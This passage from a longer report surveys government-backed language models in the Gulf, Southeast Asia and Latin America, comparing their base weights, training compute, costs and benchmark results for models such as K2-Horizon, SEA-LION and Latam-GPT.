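Abu Dhabi's other main developer is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). In August 2023 it worked with a subsidiary of the Emirati technology group G42 and the American chipmaker Cerebras to release Jais, an Arabic and English model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it from scratch on 395 billion tokens, of which 116 billion were Arabic. English text and code made up the rest, because there was too little Arabic text to teach a model general skills.

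Training a larger Jais from scratch would have needed much more computing and text, so in 2024 the developers continued pretraining Llama 2 to make versions with up to 70 billion parameters. They went back to training from scratch for Jais 2 in December 2025. Jais 3 came out in October 2026. *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) reports that the Jais platform can transcribe standard Arabic and dialects from 19 Arab countries.

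The university's general-purpose K2 line also relied for a time on another developer's model. In September 2025, MBZUAI and G42 released K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model made by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. They reported that it matched or beat much larger open-weight models, including DeepSeek V3.1, in mathematics.

Researchers at ETH Zurich disputed this within days. They found that about half of the problems in one of the mathematics tests also appeared in K2 Think's training data. They also objected that the comparison was unfair, because K2 Think had help that its rivals did not. *K2-Think* (2025) describes the help: the system generates three responses to each question, and a language model picks the best one. This can make a large difference. If a model solves a problem 60% of the time, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three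 is right is

1 − 0.4³ = 0.94

A perfect judge would thus raise the score from 60% to 94%. Real gains are smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and judges also make errors. Users may well want a system that works this way, but its score is weak evidence of whether the underlying model is better than one that had a single try.

K2 Think also ran on unusual processors from Cerebras, each the size of a whole silicon wafer. They produced about 2,000 tokens per second, ten times the usual speed, which made it practical to generate several long answers to every question.

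In December 2025 MBZUAI released K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model that it had trained from scratch. K2 Think V2 then used this model as its base instead of Qwen. *K2-V2* (2025) compares the model with Qwen2.5-72B, which was over a year old. Qwen led on MMLU by 86.1 to 75.2. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Qwen scored 34.9, while K2-V2 scored 26.3 before an extra stage of training that improved its reasoning and 55.1 after it. K2-V2's lead on GPQA Diamond therefore came entirely from the extra stage, and Qwen might have gained as much from the same training.

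MBZUAI had a clear reason to stop using Qwen, since it wanted to publish everything that went into its models but Alibaba keeps Qwen's training data private. Eric Xing, who founded the university's Institute of Foundation Models, said he wanted a reference point for "what a truly open model release can look like" (Reuters, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, 2026).

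Xing was talking about K2-Horizon, a family of six models released in September 2026. They range from a 0.9-billion-parameter model for phones to a 375-billion-parameter model for servers. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 23 billion of its parameters for each token. The day after the launch, Cornelißen noted in *K2 Horizon* (2026) that the promised training data was still missing. It has since appeared, and the technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), lists 21.6 terabytes of it, along with 380 intermediate versions of the models. For the later training stages, the institute published the software that generates the data rather than the data itself.

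K2-Horizon is the first Gulf model since Falcon 180B to compete with the best open-weight models released in the same month. Its technical report compares the largest version with four other models from around the same time, including the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. It came first or second on most tests of coding and of agentic tasks, in which a model uses software tools over several steps. On one test of tool use, it scored 65.3, beating all four as well as GPT-5.6 Terra, a closed OpenAI model. It was weaker on expert-level science. The institute chose the comparison models, which do not include Kimi K3, a model with over seven times as many parameters.

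24/7 Wall St. (2026), in *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points*, reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave the model 47 points on its general index, 30 more than its predecessor. The gain supports the claim of rapid progress, but it also shows how weak the earlier K2 models were by 2026 standards.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar build on foreign weights

Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority built the national model, ALLaM. In 2024 ALLaM's developers described versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters based on Llama 2. They added Arabic tokens to the tokenizer and continued pretraining on Arabic and English text. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter version from scratch. ALLaM later passed to HUMAIN, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up in 2025. That August, HUMAIN launched an Arabic chatbot that runs on a 34-billion-parameter version.

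HUMAIN presented its newest model, humain-m3, in September 2026. The model has 428 billion parameters and is based on MiniMax-M3, an open-weight model by the Shanghai company MiniMax. The additional training used more than a trillion tokens of Arabic. Jais is three years older, although Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World's First Arabic LLM Built on China's MiniMax-M3* (2026) calls humain-m3 the first large language model designed specifically for Arabic.

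Accounts differ on who did the work. In *大模型出海有新模式！沙特基于MiniMax底座，打造本土阿拉伯语大模型*, published on an official account of the Shanghai district where MiniMax is based, Wang (2026) says that MiniMax supplied the base model and HUMAIN's team adapted it. HUMAIN (2026) described the model in its own press release as "commissioned by HUMAIN and delivered by MiniMax". HUMAIN paid for the work and had little reason to understate its own part, so its version is more believable. If it is right, Saudi Arabia got a large Arabic model quickly but gained less experience in making one.

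HUMAIN reported that humain-m3 averaged 89.37% on seven public Arabic tests, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. HUMAIN ran the tests itself, and scores this high make it hard to tell the best models apart. At launch, researchers could try the model only as a preview on HUMAIN's platform. Wang reports that HUMAIN plans to release the weights later.

HUMAIN also works with Western companies, and in July 2026 it announced a partnership with the Canadian developer Cohere during a visit by Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney. The two will develop models for companies and governments, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere join forces on AI infrastructure* (2026). Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute* reports that HUMAIN will also set aside at least 50 megawatts of computing for Cohere's next models. If each GPU needs 1.5 kilowatts,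 including its share of the server and cooling, 50 megawatts would power about 33,000 GPUs, more than twice as many as Leonardo has. Telecompaper's *Cohere teams up with Humain to deliver sovereign AI in Middle East* gives the end of 2027 as the expected date, so the deal has not yet produced a model. But it does let Saudi Arabia provide computing that a foreign developer needs, while none of its own models has met such a need so far.

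Qatar's Fanar is smaller and has used both approaches at once. The Qatar Computing Research Institute in Doha presented it in January 2025 with two language models, each trained on about a trillion tokens of Arabic, English and code. The institute trained the 7-billion-parameter Fanar Star from scratch and made the 9-billion-parameter Fanar Prime by continuing the pretraining of Google's Gemma 2. The service sends each request to the component that suits it best, including one that looks up religious texts to answer questions about Islam. In 2026 the institute based Fanar 2.0 on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and version 3.0 is due that December. Gulf Times' *AI and cultural identity* (2026) describes Qatar's aim as AI that understands the communities it serves, a more modest goal than matching the leading laboratories.

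### What the Counterpoint index measures

Counterpoint Research, a consultancy, ranked the Middle East as the most mature region for sovereign AI in the first half of 2026 and put Falcon H1 first in the world. Its index covers 170 models in more than 80 countries. Middle East AI News lists four criteria:

- whether a government owns or leads the project
- whether the developer trained the model from scratch
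- how well the model covers the local language
- how widely people use it

Falcon H1 led on all four. A government institute owns it and trained it from scratch. It has an Arabic version and is part of TAMM, the app Abu Dhabi residents use for government services.

None of these criteria measures general capability. A government that put its own mediocre model into a compulsory tax app could score well, while a private company such as Mistral would lose points for its ownership even if its models were better. The criteria also don't cover chips, so a model can come first even if its developer depends on American hardware. The ranking is reasonable evidence that the Emirates have put a domestically developed model to public use, but not that they are close to the frontier.

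The index's counts may be more useful than its ranking. Worldwide, 56% of the sovereign models it covers are adapted from existing open models. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Middle East Leads Global Sovereign AI Race, UAE Tops Counterpoint Index* puts the share at nearly 80% in Central Asia and Africa and adds that Iran also relies mainly on adapted models. The Emirates are unusual in having two institutions that regularly train models from scratch.

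### What state money bought

The compute formula from the previous section makes it possible to compare the Gulf's training runs. For mixture-of-experts models, the formula includes only the parameters used for each token.

| Model | Released | Starting weights | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | May 2023 | Random | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
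| Jais 13B | August 2023 | Random | 13 billion | 395 billion | 3.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | Random | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Falcon H1 34B | May 2025 | Random | 34 billion | 18 trillion | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| K2-Horizon 32B | September 2026 | Random | 32 billion | 23.8 trillion | 4.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| K2-Horizon 375B | September 2026 | Random | 375 billion (23.6 billion in use) | 17 trillion | 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
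| humain-m3 | September 2026 | MiniMax-M3 | 428 billion (23 billion in use) | Over 1 trillion more | At least 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> more |

The Gulf's largest training runs hardly grew between 2023 and 2026. Falcon 180B took more compute in 2023 than the largest K2-Horizon model did in 2026, but only about a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Developers got more capability from the same compute because they had better data and designs, many of them published by others. K2-Horizon's 3.7-, 7- and 32-billion-parameter models take their basic dimensions from Alibaba's Qwen3, and its two mixture-of-experts models follow a design by DeepSeek.

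A wealthy state could easily afford the computing for these runs. The six K2-Horizon models together took about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The institute used Nvidia H200 GPUs, each of which can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. At 35% of that speed, the runs would take roughly 7 million GPU-hours and cost about $15 million at the $2 per hour assumed earlier. This leaves out salaries, experiments, reinforcement learning and the generation of about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, which together may well have cost more. On the same assumptions, the extra training for humain-m3 would have cost a few hundred thousand dollars, plus whatever MiniMax charged.

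Training from scratch cost more, but it also gave the institute experience with training failures. While it was training its largest model, the prediction error jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The monitoring software restarted the run from a recently saved version, but the error kept jumping at almost the same point until engineers went back 3,500 steps. A little later, the software restarted from another saved version more than forty times before the engineers stepped in again. The institute has published the logs, so other teams can study how it handled these failures.

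Gulf developers still needed American suppliers. The institute trained the K2-Horizon models on Nvidia chips and kept backup copies in Amazon's cloud. It could keep using and improving its models if Alibaba or Meta stopped publishing weights, but it would struggle to train the next generation if Washington blocked chip sales. HUMAIN is in a weaker position because it would also need MiniMax or another outside developer for its next large model. It has spread that risk by dealing with both Chinese and American companies. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China's MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) describes Saudi Arabia as deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing major partnerships with American technology companies.

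## Southeast Asia since 2023

Southeast Asia's nearly 700 million people speak more than 1,000 languages, most of which have little text online. Developers there also generally have much less money than those in the Gulf. Most of the region's large models are therefore adaptations of foreign ones.

Southeast Asia's best-documented model family is SEA-LION, short for Southeast Asian Languages in One Network. AI Singapore, a state-funded programme hosted by the National University of Singapore, trained the first version from scratch, then built later versions on weights from Meta, Google, Alibaba, a Swiss public project and Nvidia. Elsewhere in the region, companies have funded the best-known models.

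### How SEA-LION changed its base

The table combines the version list in AI Singapore's *Southeast Asian Languages in One Network* with details from papers and model cards (developers' notes on their models). The token counts for the two largest v4 models come from *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on another model for the region. B stands for billion parameters.

| Version | Released | Starting weights | Added training |
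|---|---|---|---|
| v1 (3B, 7B) | December 2023 | Random | 980 billion tokens in 11 languages |
| v2 (8B) | July 2024 | Llama 3 | Up to 50 billion tokens in regional languages |
| v3 (8B, 9B, 70B) | Late 2024 | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 | 200 billion tokens in 11 languages for the 8B and 9B versions |
| v3.5 (8B, 70B) | 2025 | SEA-LION v3 | Fine-tuning for reasoning |
| v4 (27B) | 2025 | Gemma 3 | About 500 billion tokens in 11 languages |
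| v4 (32B) | November 2025 | Qwen3 | About 100 billion tokens in 7 languages |
| v4 (4B, 8B) | By February 2026 | Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL, Apertus | Fine-tuning |
| v4.5 (27B and a small version) | May 2026 | Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 | Distillation in English and 7 regional languages |
| v4.8 (30B, 120B) | September 2026 | Nemotron 3 | 150 billion tokens (30B) and 33.5 billion (120B), then distillation |

Version 1 had its own tokenizer, designed for the region's scripts. But according to AI Singapore's model card, *SEA-LION-v1-7B*, only 13% of its training tokens were in Southeast Asian languages, and about half of those were Vietnamese. The developers had just 270 million tokens of Lao and used each one four times. Training the 7-billion-parameter model took 256 GPUs 22 days, or about 135,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $270,000 at the $2 per hour assumed earlier. The model scored 27% on MMLU, where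 guessing gets 25%. Meta had used about twelve times as much compute for its largest model of early 2023.

AI Singapore moved to Llama 3 in July 2024, explaining that continued pretraining "might be more sustainable over the longer-run" (AI Singapore, 2024). Meta had already trained the model in general skills, so the team could use its own computing for regional languages.

For v3, the team tried several mixtures of text in trial runs of 10 billion tokens each and settled on 55% Southeast Asian languages, 25% English and 20% code (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *SEA-LION*). The team chose Gemma 2 as a base model because it did best on multilingual tests, and also used Llama 3.1 to show that the method worked on a weaker one. Continued pretraining on 64 GPUs took six days for Llama and ten for Gemma. It damaged Llama's ability to follow instructions, so the team fine-tuned the model and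 then merged its weights with those of other models in the same family.

For v4, AI Singapore wanted a model that could also process images and was small enough to run cheaply. It chose Gemma 3, whose tokenizer already handled the region's languages well. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* says Gemma's training data probably already included most of the good public text in languages such as Indonesian, so the team got better results with text that was new to the model. Other teams adapting general models will probably also find public text less useful as those models are trained on more of the public web.

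Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM* (2025) describes additional training of the Qwen version on over 100 billion tokens of regional data, while AI Singapore's version list mentions only fine-tuning.

Version 4.5 of AI Singapore's SEA-LION skipped continued pretraining. Its larger model was instead trained on the outputs of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, according to the model card for *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*. This was quicker, but it relied on a Chinese model for skill in Burmese and Thai.

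### How SEA-HELM tests regional languages

AI Singapore built its own benchmark, SEA-HELM, to avoid relying on machine-translated English questions. The first version, described in *SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025), covered Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. The team later added Malay and Burmese.

The tests cover reading, translation, summarising, reasoning, conversation, grammar and toxic language. For Filipino, 150 prompts describe everyday situations and test whether the model can identify what is culturally appropriate. Native speakers helped to write or adapt the questions. They dropped instructions that make no sense in some scripts, such as changing capital letters in Thai, which has none.

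In the instruction test, a model also has to answer in the right language. If it follows 80% of the instructions but answers in the right language only 90% of the time, it gets 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. SEA-HELM then adjusts each task's score for guessing:

adjusted score = 100 × (s − g) / (100 − g)

Here s is the model's score and g is the score expected from random guessing, both in per cent. On questions with four options, a raw score of 70% becomes 60. The software averages these results by skill, then by language, then across languages, so every language counts equally, although far more people in the region speak Indonesian than Tamil.

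A model can lose points on the benchmark for reasons unrelated to language. For many tasks, it has to put a set word such as *Jawaban*, Indonesian for "answer", before its reply, and if it omits the word, the software counts the reply as missing. AI Singapore builds both the benchmark and some of the models ranked on it. The benchmark is still useful because its questions are published and native speakers are involved, but it is of little use for judging a model's ability in advanced science or programming.

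### How much adaptation adds

Susanto and colleagues compared the v3 models with their own bases and with stronger general models in early 2025:

| Model | Average | Indonesian | Vietnamese | Thai | Tamil | Filipino |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 68.9 | 74.5 | 68.1 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.3 | 72.1 | 68.0 | 62.3 | 66.5 | 72.6 |
| SEA-LION v3 70B | 67.1 | 71.1 | 68.3 | 61.9 | 63.9 | 70.5 |
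| Its base, Llama 3.1 70B | 61.9 | 67.8 | 63.4 | 56.1 | 53.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.9 | 70.4 | 68.3 | 59.7 | 56.6 | 69.4 |
| SEA-LION v3 9B | 63.2 | 65.1 | 64.2 | 59.9 | 59.6 | 67.2 |
| Its base, Gemma 2 9B | 60.0 | 62.7 | 60.3 | 57.4 | 57.6 | 62.2 |
| SEA-LION v3 8B | 55.7 | 60.6 | 59.9 | 53.7 | 47.7 | 56.5 |
| Its base, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7 | 53.4 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 13.4 | 42.6 |

Adaptation added 16 points to the small Llama model, whose Tamil was very poor, but only 3.2 to Gemma. The unadapted Gemma still beat the adapted small Llama by more than four points, so a developer could gain more by choosing a better base model than by training a worse one for a week.

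The largest SEA-LION model scored within two points of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. Each result came from a single run without error bars, so the order of the top three is uncertain. OpenAI also had stronger reasoning models by then, and the adapted SEA-LION model was much further from the frontier in general ability.

Newer general models erase much of the gain from adaptation. Meta released Llama 3.3 five months after Llama 3.1, and it gained 3.0 of the 5.2 points that adaptation had added at the same size. In Vietnamese it matched the whole gain, but in Tamil only about a third. AI Singapore can repeat its training on each new base model, which helps explain why it keeps switching.

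Adapting a model can also weaken some of its skills, even as it adds regional knowledge. The AI laboratory of Sea, a Singaporean company, built Sailor2 on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Before fine-tuning, Sailor2's 8-billion-parameter version scored 49.0, ahead of Qwen's 45.5. After fine-tuning, it scored 42.2, below the 46.1 of Qwen's own assistant. Ng and colleagues found that the adapted assistant was better at Indonesian conversation but followed only 50% of instructions in Indonesian, compared with 82% for Qwen's.

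### Burmese and Tamil on an Nvidia base

The September 2026 release shows that general progress does not reach every language. On an updated SEA-HELM, whose results are not comparable with earlier ones, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 70.8 in Indonesian but only 21.8 in Tamil and 5.0 in Burmese. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports that adaptation raised these scores to 73.1, 56.4 and 31.4. The overall average rose from 49.3 to 63.4.

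The smaller version gained much less, 4.7 points over its base model, and its Thai score fell slightly. The paper's abstract instead compares it with Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a newer Nvidia model that scored slightly worse than that base. Lightning scored 17.2 in Tamil, against 22.5 for the older base, so a newer general model can be worse in a neglected language.

The tokenizer is part of the problem. AI Singapore kept Nvidia's tokenizer, which uses about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer. Extending its vocabulary would probably have helped, but the team left this for later.

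After continued pretraining, the team used a form of distillation in which the student writes the answers itself. A 550-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the teacher, then gives its own probabilities for each next token. Training reduces the difference:

loss = Σ<sub>x</sub> p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

Here p(x) is the probability that the student gives to token x and q(x) is the teacher's. To save computing, the team compares only the tokens to which the teacher gives the highest probabilities. The loss is high if the student gives 60% to a word that has a very low probability under the teacher. The student therefore gets corrections for its own mistakes and practice in recovering from them, which it would not get by only copying finished answers.

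Training both models took about 13,000 GPU-hours, a tenth of what the 7-billion-parameter v1 needed. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $26,000. Singapore's language model programme has a budget of S$70 million, which also covers a second model for speech. Final training runs must therefore account for a tiny part of the spending, with most of it probably going to salaries, data and experiments.

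### Indonesia, Thailand, Malaysia and Vietnam

| Model | Who paid | Base and size | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahabat-AI (Indonesia) | Indosat and GoTo | SEA-LION on Llama 3 (8B) and Gemma 2 (9B); later Llama (70B) | Chatbots and business services |
| Typhoon (Thailand) | SCBX, a banking group | Mistral, Llama, Qwen and Gemma; 1B to 72B | Thai-language tools for companies and developers |
| ILMU (Malaysia) | YTL, a conglomerate | The company says it trained from scratch; size undisclosed at launch | Chatbot, business services, the digital bank Ryt |
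| KiLM (Vietnam) | Zalo, a messaging company | Trained from scratch; 7B and 13B | Assistants in the Zalo app |

Indonesian companies built Sahabat-AI on foreign models. Meta and Google trained the original weights, AI Singapore improved their performance in Southeast Asian languages, and the Indonesian companies trained them further in Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese. They released the first versions in November 2024 and a 70-billion-parameter one in 2025. Gordon (2026) reports in *'Sovereign AI' is really about having a choice* that Indosat, one of Indonesia's largest telecoms companies, was still developing the model in September 2026. More than 200 million people speak Indonesian, so the companies have a large potential market even if theirs is not the best general model.

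SCB 10X, the technology investment arm of Siam Commercial Bank's parent company, SCBX, develops Typhoon. It first built on the French model Mistral 7B, and its 2024 releases included versions based on Llama and Qwen. In 2025 it released models built on Gemma 3 and then on Qwen3. SCB 10X and Gojek, GoTo's Indonesian ride-hailing company, also work with AI Singapore to check whether SEA-LION meets real users' expectations. According to SCB 10X, one of the main difficulties is mixed speech such as Taglish, a blend of Tagalog and English.

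YTL launched ILMU in August 2025 and describes it as a Malaysian model built from the ground up. It offered the model as a closed service, so outsiders could not inspect the weights to check that claim. If the claim is right, YTL does not depend on another developer's base model, though its customers still depend on YTL.

Vietnam has several competing models and no clear national leader. KiLM reaches the most people because its developer, Zalo, runs the country's most popular messaging app. VinAI, then part of the conglomerate Vingroup, trained the 3.7-billion-parameter model PhoGPT from scratch. In 2025 the American chip company Qualcomm bought the division that had grown out of VinAI's generative AI work, and with it much of the engineering team Vietnam had trained.

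### Politics, quality and suppliers' help

TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (November 2025) presented the Qwen version as a move away from Meta, but the other releases contradict any suggestion that Singapore was turning towards China. AI Singapore also built v4 on Google's Gemma and the Swiss Apertus, used both Qwen and Gemma for v4.5, and chose Nvidia for v4.8. Even before the supposed switch, Ng and colleagues had used Gemma 2 and the Chinese model Qwen2.5 to generate five million of the fine-tuning examples for v3, whose base models were both American.

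Quality explains many of these choices, especially the choice of Gemma. All the weights are free to download, so price matters mainly when running the models. At four bits per weight, a 32-billion-parameter model needs 16 gigabytes and can run on a good laptop. Licences matter too. Meta's places some restrictions on commercial use that also apply to adapted models, while AI Singapore could release the Qwen version of v4.5 under the permissive MIT licence.

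The choice of Nemotron is harder to explain this way, since its Burmese and Tamil were so poor. The results table in *SEA-LION-v4.8* lists Nvidia as co-developer, which suggests the company's help was part of the attraction. Google's engineers had nearly doubled the speed of each training step for the Gemma version, and Alibaba Cloud gave technical support for the Qwen version. In return, suppliers gain users for their models and cloud services. Alibaba had already shown interest in the region by releasing its own Southeast Asian model, SeaLLM, within days of the first SEA-LION, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Speaking in Code* (2025).

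Using several suppliers may itself be a political choice. Ho Teck Hua, AI Singapore's founding executive chairman, discussed the country's role as a trusted, neutral AI hub in an interview published by NTU Singapore (2025). SEA-LION's use of American, Chinese and Swiss models fits that role well. It also makes the programme less dependent on any one company, though the programme still needs some company to keep publishing good weights.

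### What the region gained

AI Singapore has shared much of its work with other developers, including its models, its tests and over a trillion tokens of text in 13 regional languages and dialects, according to Computer Weekly. Developers have used SEA-LION to make tools for migrant workers and small businesses. *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges* describes the first summit for such projects, held in 2025, where one team showed a tool for handling workers' complaints in Thailand. Organisations can keep such complaints private by running the models on their own machines. They have to add their own safeguards, because AI Singapore has not trained v4.5 for safety, according to its model card. In February 2026 the programme released SEA-Guard, a separate set of models that detect unsafe content.

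The programme also built a lasting team. The model cards list 20 people for v1 and 41 for v4.5, including 14 of the original 20. But their recent experience is in adapting models, and AI Singapore has not released one trained from scratch since 2023. If foreign companies stopped publishing weights, it would need much more computing power and probably new skills.

SEA-LION has not given the region a general-purpose near-frontier model of its own, and the government acknowledges this. Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, said it was "not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards". In GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, Mark Pereira of AI Singapore describes its main role as giving global models the regional nuance they lack. A Thai office could use SEA-LION to understand a complaint,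 but it would still depend on a stronger foreign model for harder work, such as analysing a difficult contract.

Language coverage also remains uneven. SEA-HELM does not test Khmer, Cambodia's main language, and the continued pretraining for v4.8 included no dedicated Filipino text, although fine-tuning did. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects. Cambodia and the Philippines first appeared in it in the first half of 2026, as did a regional project in Sarawak, Malaysia. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) classifies 80% of that period's new projects worldwide as infrastructure, such as data centres, so a first entry shows government support but does not mean that a country has a working language model.

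## Latin America since 2023

There is far more text online in Spanish and Portuguese than in Burmese or Tamil, so Latin American developers can start from general models that already work well in the region's main languages. Those models are weaker on regional knowledge, such as laws, dishes, slang and local history. A Brazilian company and a Chilean research centre have made the best-known attempts to add that knowledge, and both started from Meta's weights.

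### Sabiá and other Brazilian models

Maritaca AI, a company in Campinas, was quick to use Meta's first LLaMA models. Pires, Abonizio and colleagues (2023) describe its experiment in *Sabiá*. They continued the pretraining of LLaMA 7B and 65B and an older open model, GPT-J, on Portuguese web pages, using at most 3% of the original computing. The LLaMA versions processed about 10 billion additional tokens, so the largest needed

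6 × (65 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × 10<sup>10</sup> = 3.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP

or 0.7% of Meta's original run. At the speed and price assumed for Prelude, that would cost about $17,000.

On 14 Portuguese datasets, the small LLaMA's average score rose from 33.0 to 48.5, and the largest Sabiá scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The team also compared tests written in Portuguese with tests translated from English, and found that most of the benefit came from knowledge of Brazil rather than a better grasp of the language. The advantage shrank three months later, when Meta released Llama 2 7B, which scored 43.7 with no special training in Portuguese.

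Maritaca published the weights of its small Sabiá model but offered its next models only as a paid service. It reported that Sabiá-2, released in March 2024, matched or beat GPT-4 in 23 of 64 Brazilian exams at a tenth of the price per token, but was weak in mathematics and coding. Maritaca said that Sabiá-3, released later that year, had an average score that matched those of the leading models at a third to a quarter of their price. Maritaca ran these tests itself, mostly on Brazilian subjects, so the results are better evidence of the models' value to a Brazilian law firm than of their general capability.

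Other Portuguese-language models also rely on foreign companies. WideLabs, a Brazilian company, presented Amazônia IA in 2024 with support from Nvidia and Oracle. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a family of open Portuguese models whose developers used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to generate 9.3 billion tokens of training text, partly from Brazilian theses, legal documents and blogs.

Brazil's government has much more money to spend than any of these developers. In July 2024 it presented a national AI plan totaling R$23 billion (about $4 billion) through 2028. More than half was for business innovation, and about a quarter was for infrastructure and development, including a supercomputer meant to rank among the world's five most powerful. The plan also called for advanced Portuguese models trained on national data.

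Large models funded by the plan itself are harder to identify. In 2025 the Federal University of Goiás and its partners, including Google DeepMind, released GAIA, a version of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 further trained in Portuguese. The state government of Piauí has backed another Portuguese-language model, SoberanIA.

### How CENIA built Latam-GPT

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) began work on Latam-GPT in October 2023. Most developers copy their training text from the web, often without permission. *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports that CENIA's staff went "door to door" to universities, libraries, ministries and foundations and signed agreements with them. CENIA publishes the index with a United Nations commission, so this is largely the project's own account.

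Latam-GPT's first partners included a digital rights foundation in Argentina and three research institutes in Mexico. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* mentions court decisions from Buenos Aires, Peruvian library records and Colombian school textbooks. CENIA hoped for 100 gigabytes of text and got over 900, or roughly 200 billion tokens. Its staff then removed personal data, duplicates and offensive passages. Patricia Díaz, a Uruguayan lawyer who advises the project, considers uncertainty about copyright one of its main challenges.

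Counts of Latam-GPT's partners vary. IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* gives more than 60 institutions and eight countries, while Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT navigates the gap between regional aspiration and market realities* gives 33 institutional alliances and 15 countries. The model card on Hugging Face lists over 75 institutions and text from 20 countries. Its country count is probably higher because text can come from countries without a partner.

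CENIA used the text to continue the pretraining of Llama 3.1 70B. In slides from 2026, Florez (2026), in *LatamGPT*, gives 300 billion tokens and 128 or 256 Nvidia H200 GPUs. Omar Florez leads the pretraining team. The run therefore took about

6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (3 × 10<sup>11</sup>) = 1.26 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

This is about 2% of the compute Meta used to train the base model. At the H200 speed assumed for K2-Horizon, it would take 100,000 GPU-hours, or 16 days on 256 GPUs, and cost $200,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Particle News' *Chile launches Latam-GPT open-source AI model built for Latin America* puts the first version's funding at about $550,000, which leaves room for experiments and failed runs. Soto and colleagues put the whole project at close to $3 million, mostly CENIA's money, with contributions from CAF (a regional development bank) and others.

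Much of the work on LatamGPT was done in Latin America, but the starting weights came from Meta and some of the computing took place on Amazon's servers in the United States. The project's page, *LATAM GPT*, nonetheless describes the model as "built entirely in the region".

### What CENIA promised and what it released

Latin America Reports' *Latam GPT* gave September 2025 as the date for the model's first version, and CENIA later aimed for the end of that year. Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, presented the model on 10 February 2026, saying "we're defending our identity and our right to exist", but the public still could not download it. Featherless AI's *Llama 3.1 70B LatamGPT SFT 1.0* (2026) gives 29 May as the date the weights were published, and the project announced them on 1 June.

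Álvaro Soto, CENIA's director, had described Latam-GPT as an engine that others could build their own cars around. That suggests a base model, but the only model CENIA released was a finished assistant, which is harder to adapt cleanly. CENIA also published two sets of test questions. In the model card, it promised to release the training text and a technical report "soon", but the report had not appeared when the first outside tests came out that June. Florez's slides list preference training with DPO as the last stage, but the model card mentions only fine-tuning.

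CENIA planned to train later versions at a new computing centre at the University of Tarapacá in Arica, in Chile's far north. Soto and colleagues expected the centre to open within months. Particle News put the cost of its supercomputer at $4.5 million to $5 million. In December 2026, Cooperativa's *Congreso Futuro* (2026) still referred to a project to install the centre.

### Local knowledge and general ability

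CENIA published no test results with the weights, so the researcher Vladimir Araujo ran tests in Spanish and reported them in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)*. Araujo has written a paper with Soto, but his conclusions about LatamGPT were fairly critical. The scores are percentages, except for EQ-Bench, which uses its own 0-to-100 scale.

| Test | Subject | Latam-GPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
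|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO | Regional culture, 104,847 questions | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque | Regional culture, 500 questions | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX | Academic subjects | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM | School mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| EQ-Bench | Understanding emotions | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| HeadQA | Medical exams | 51.2 | 50.4 | Invalid result | 52.0 |

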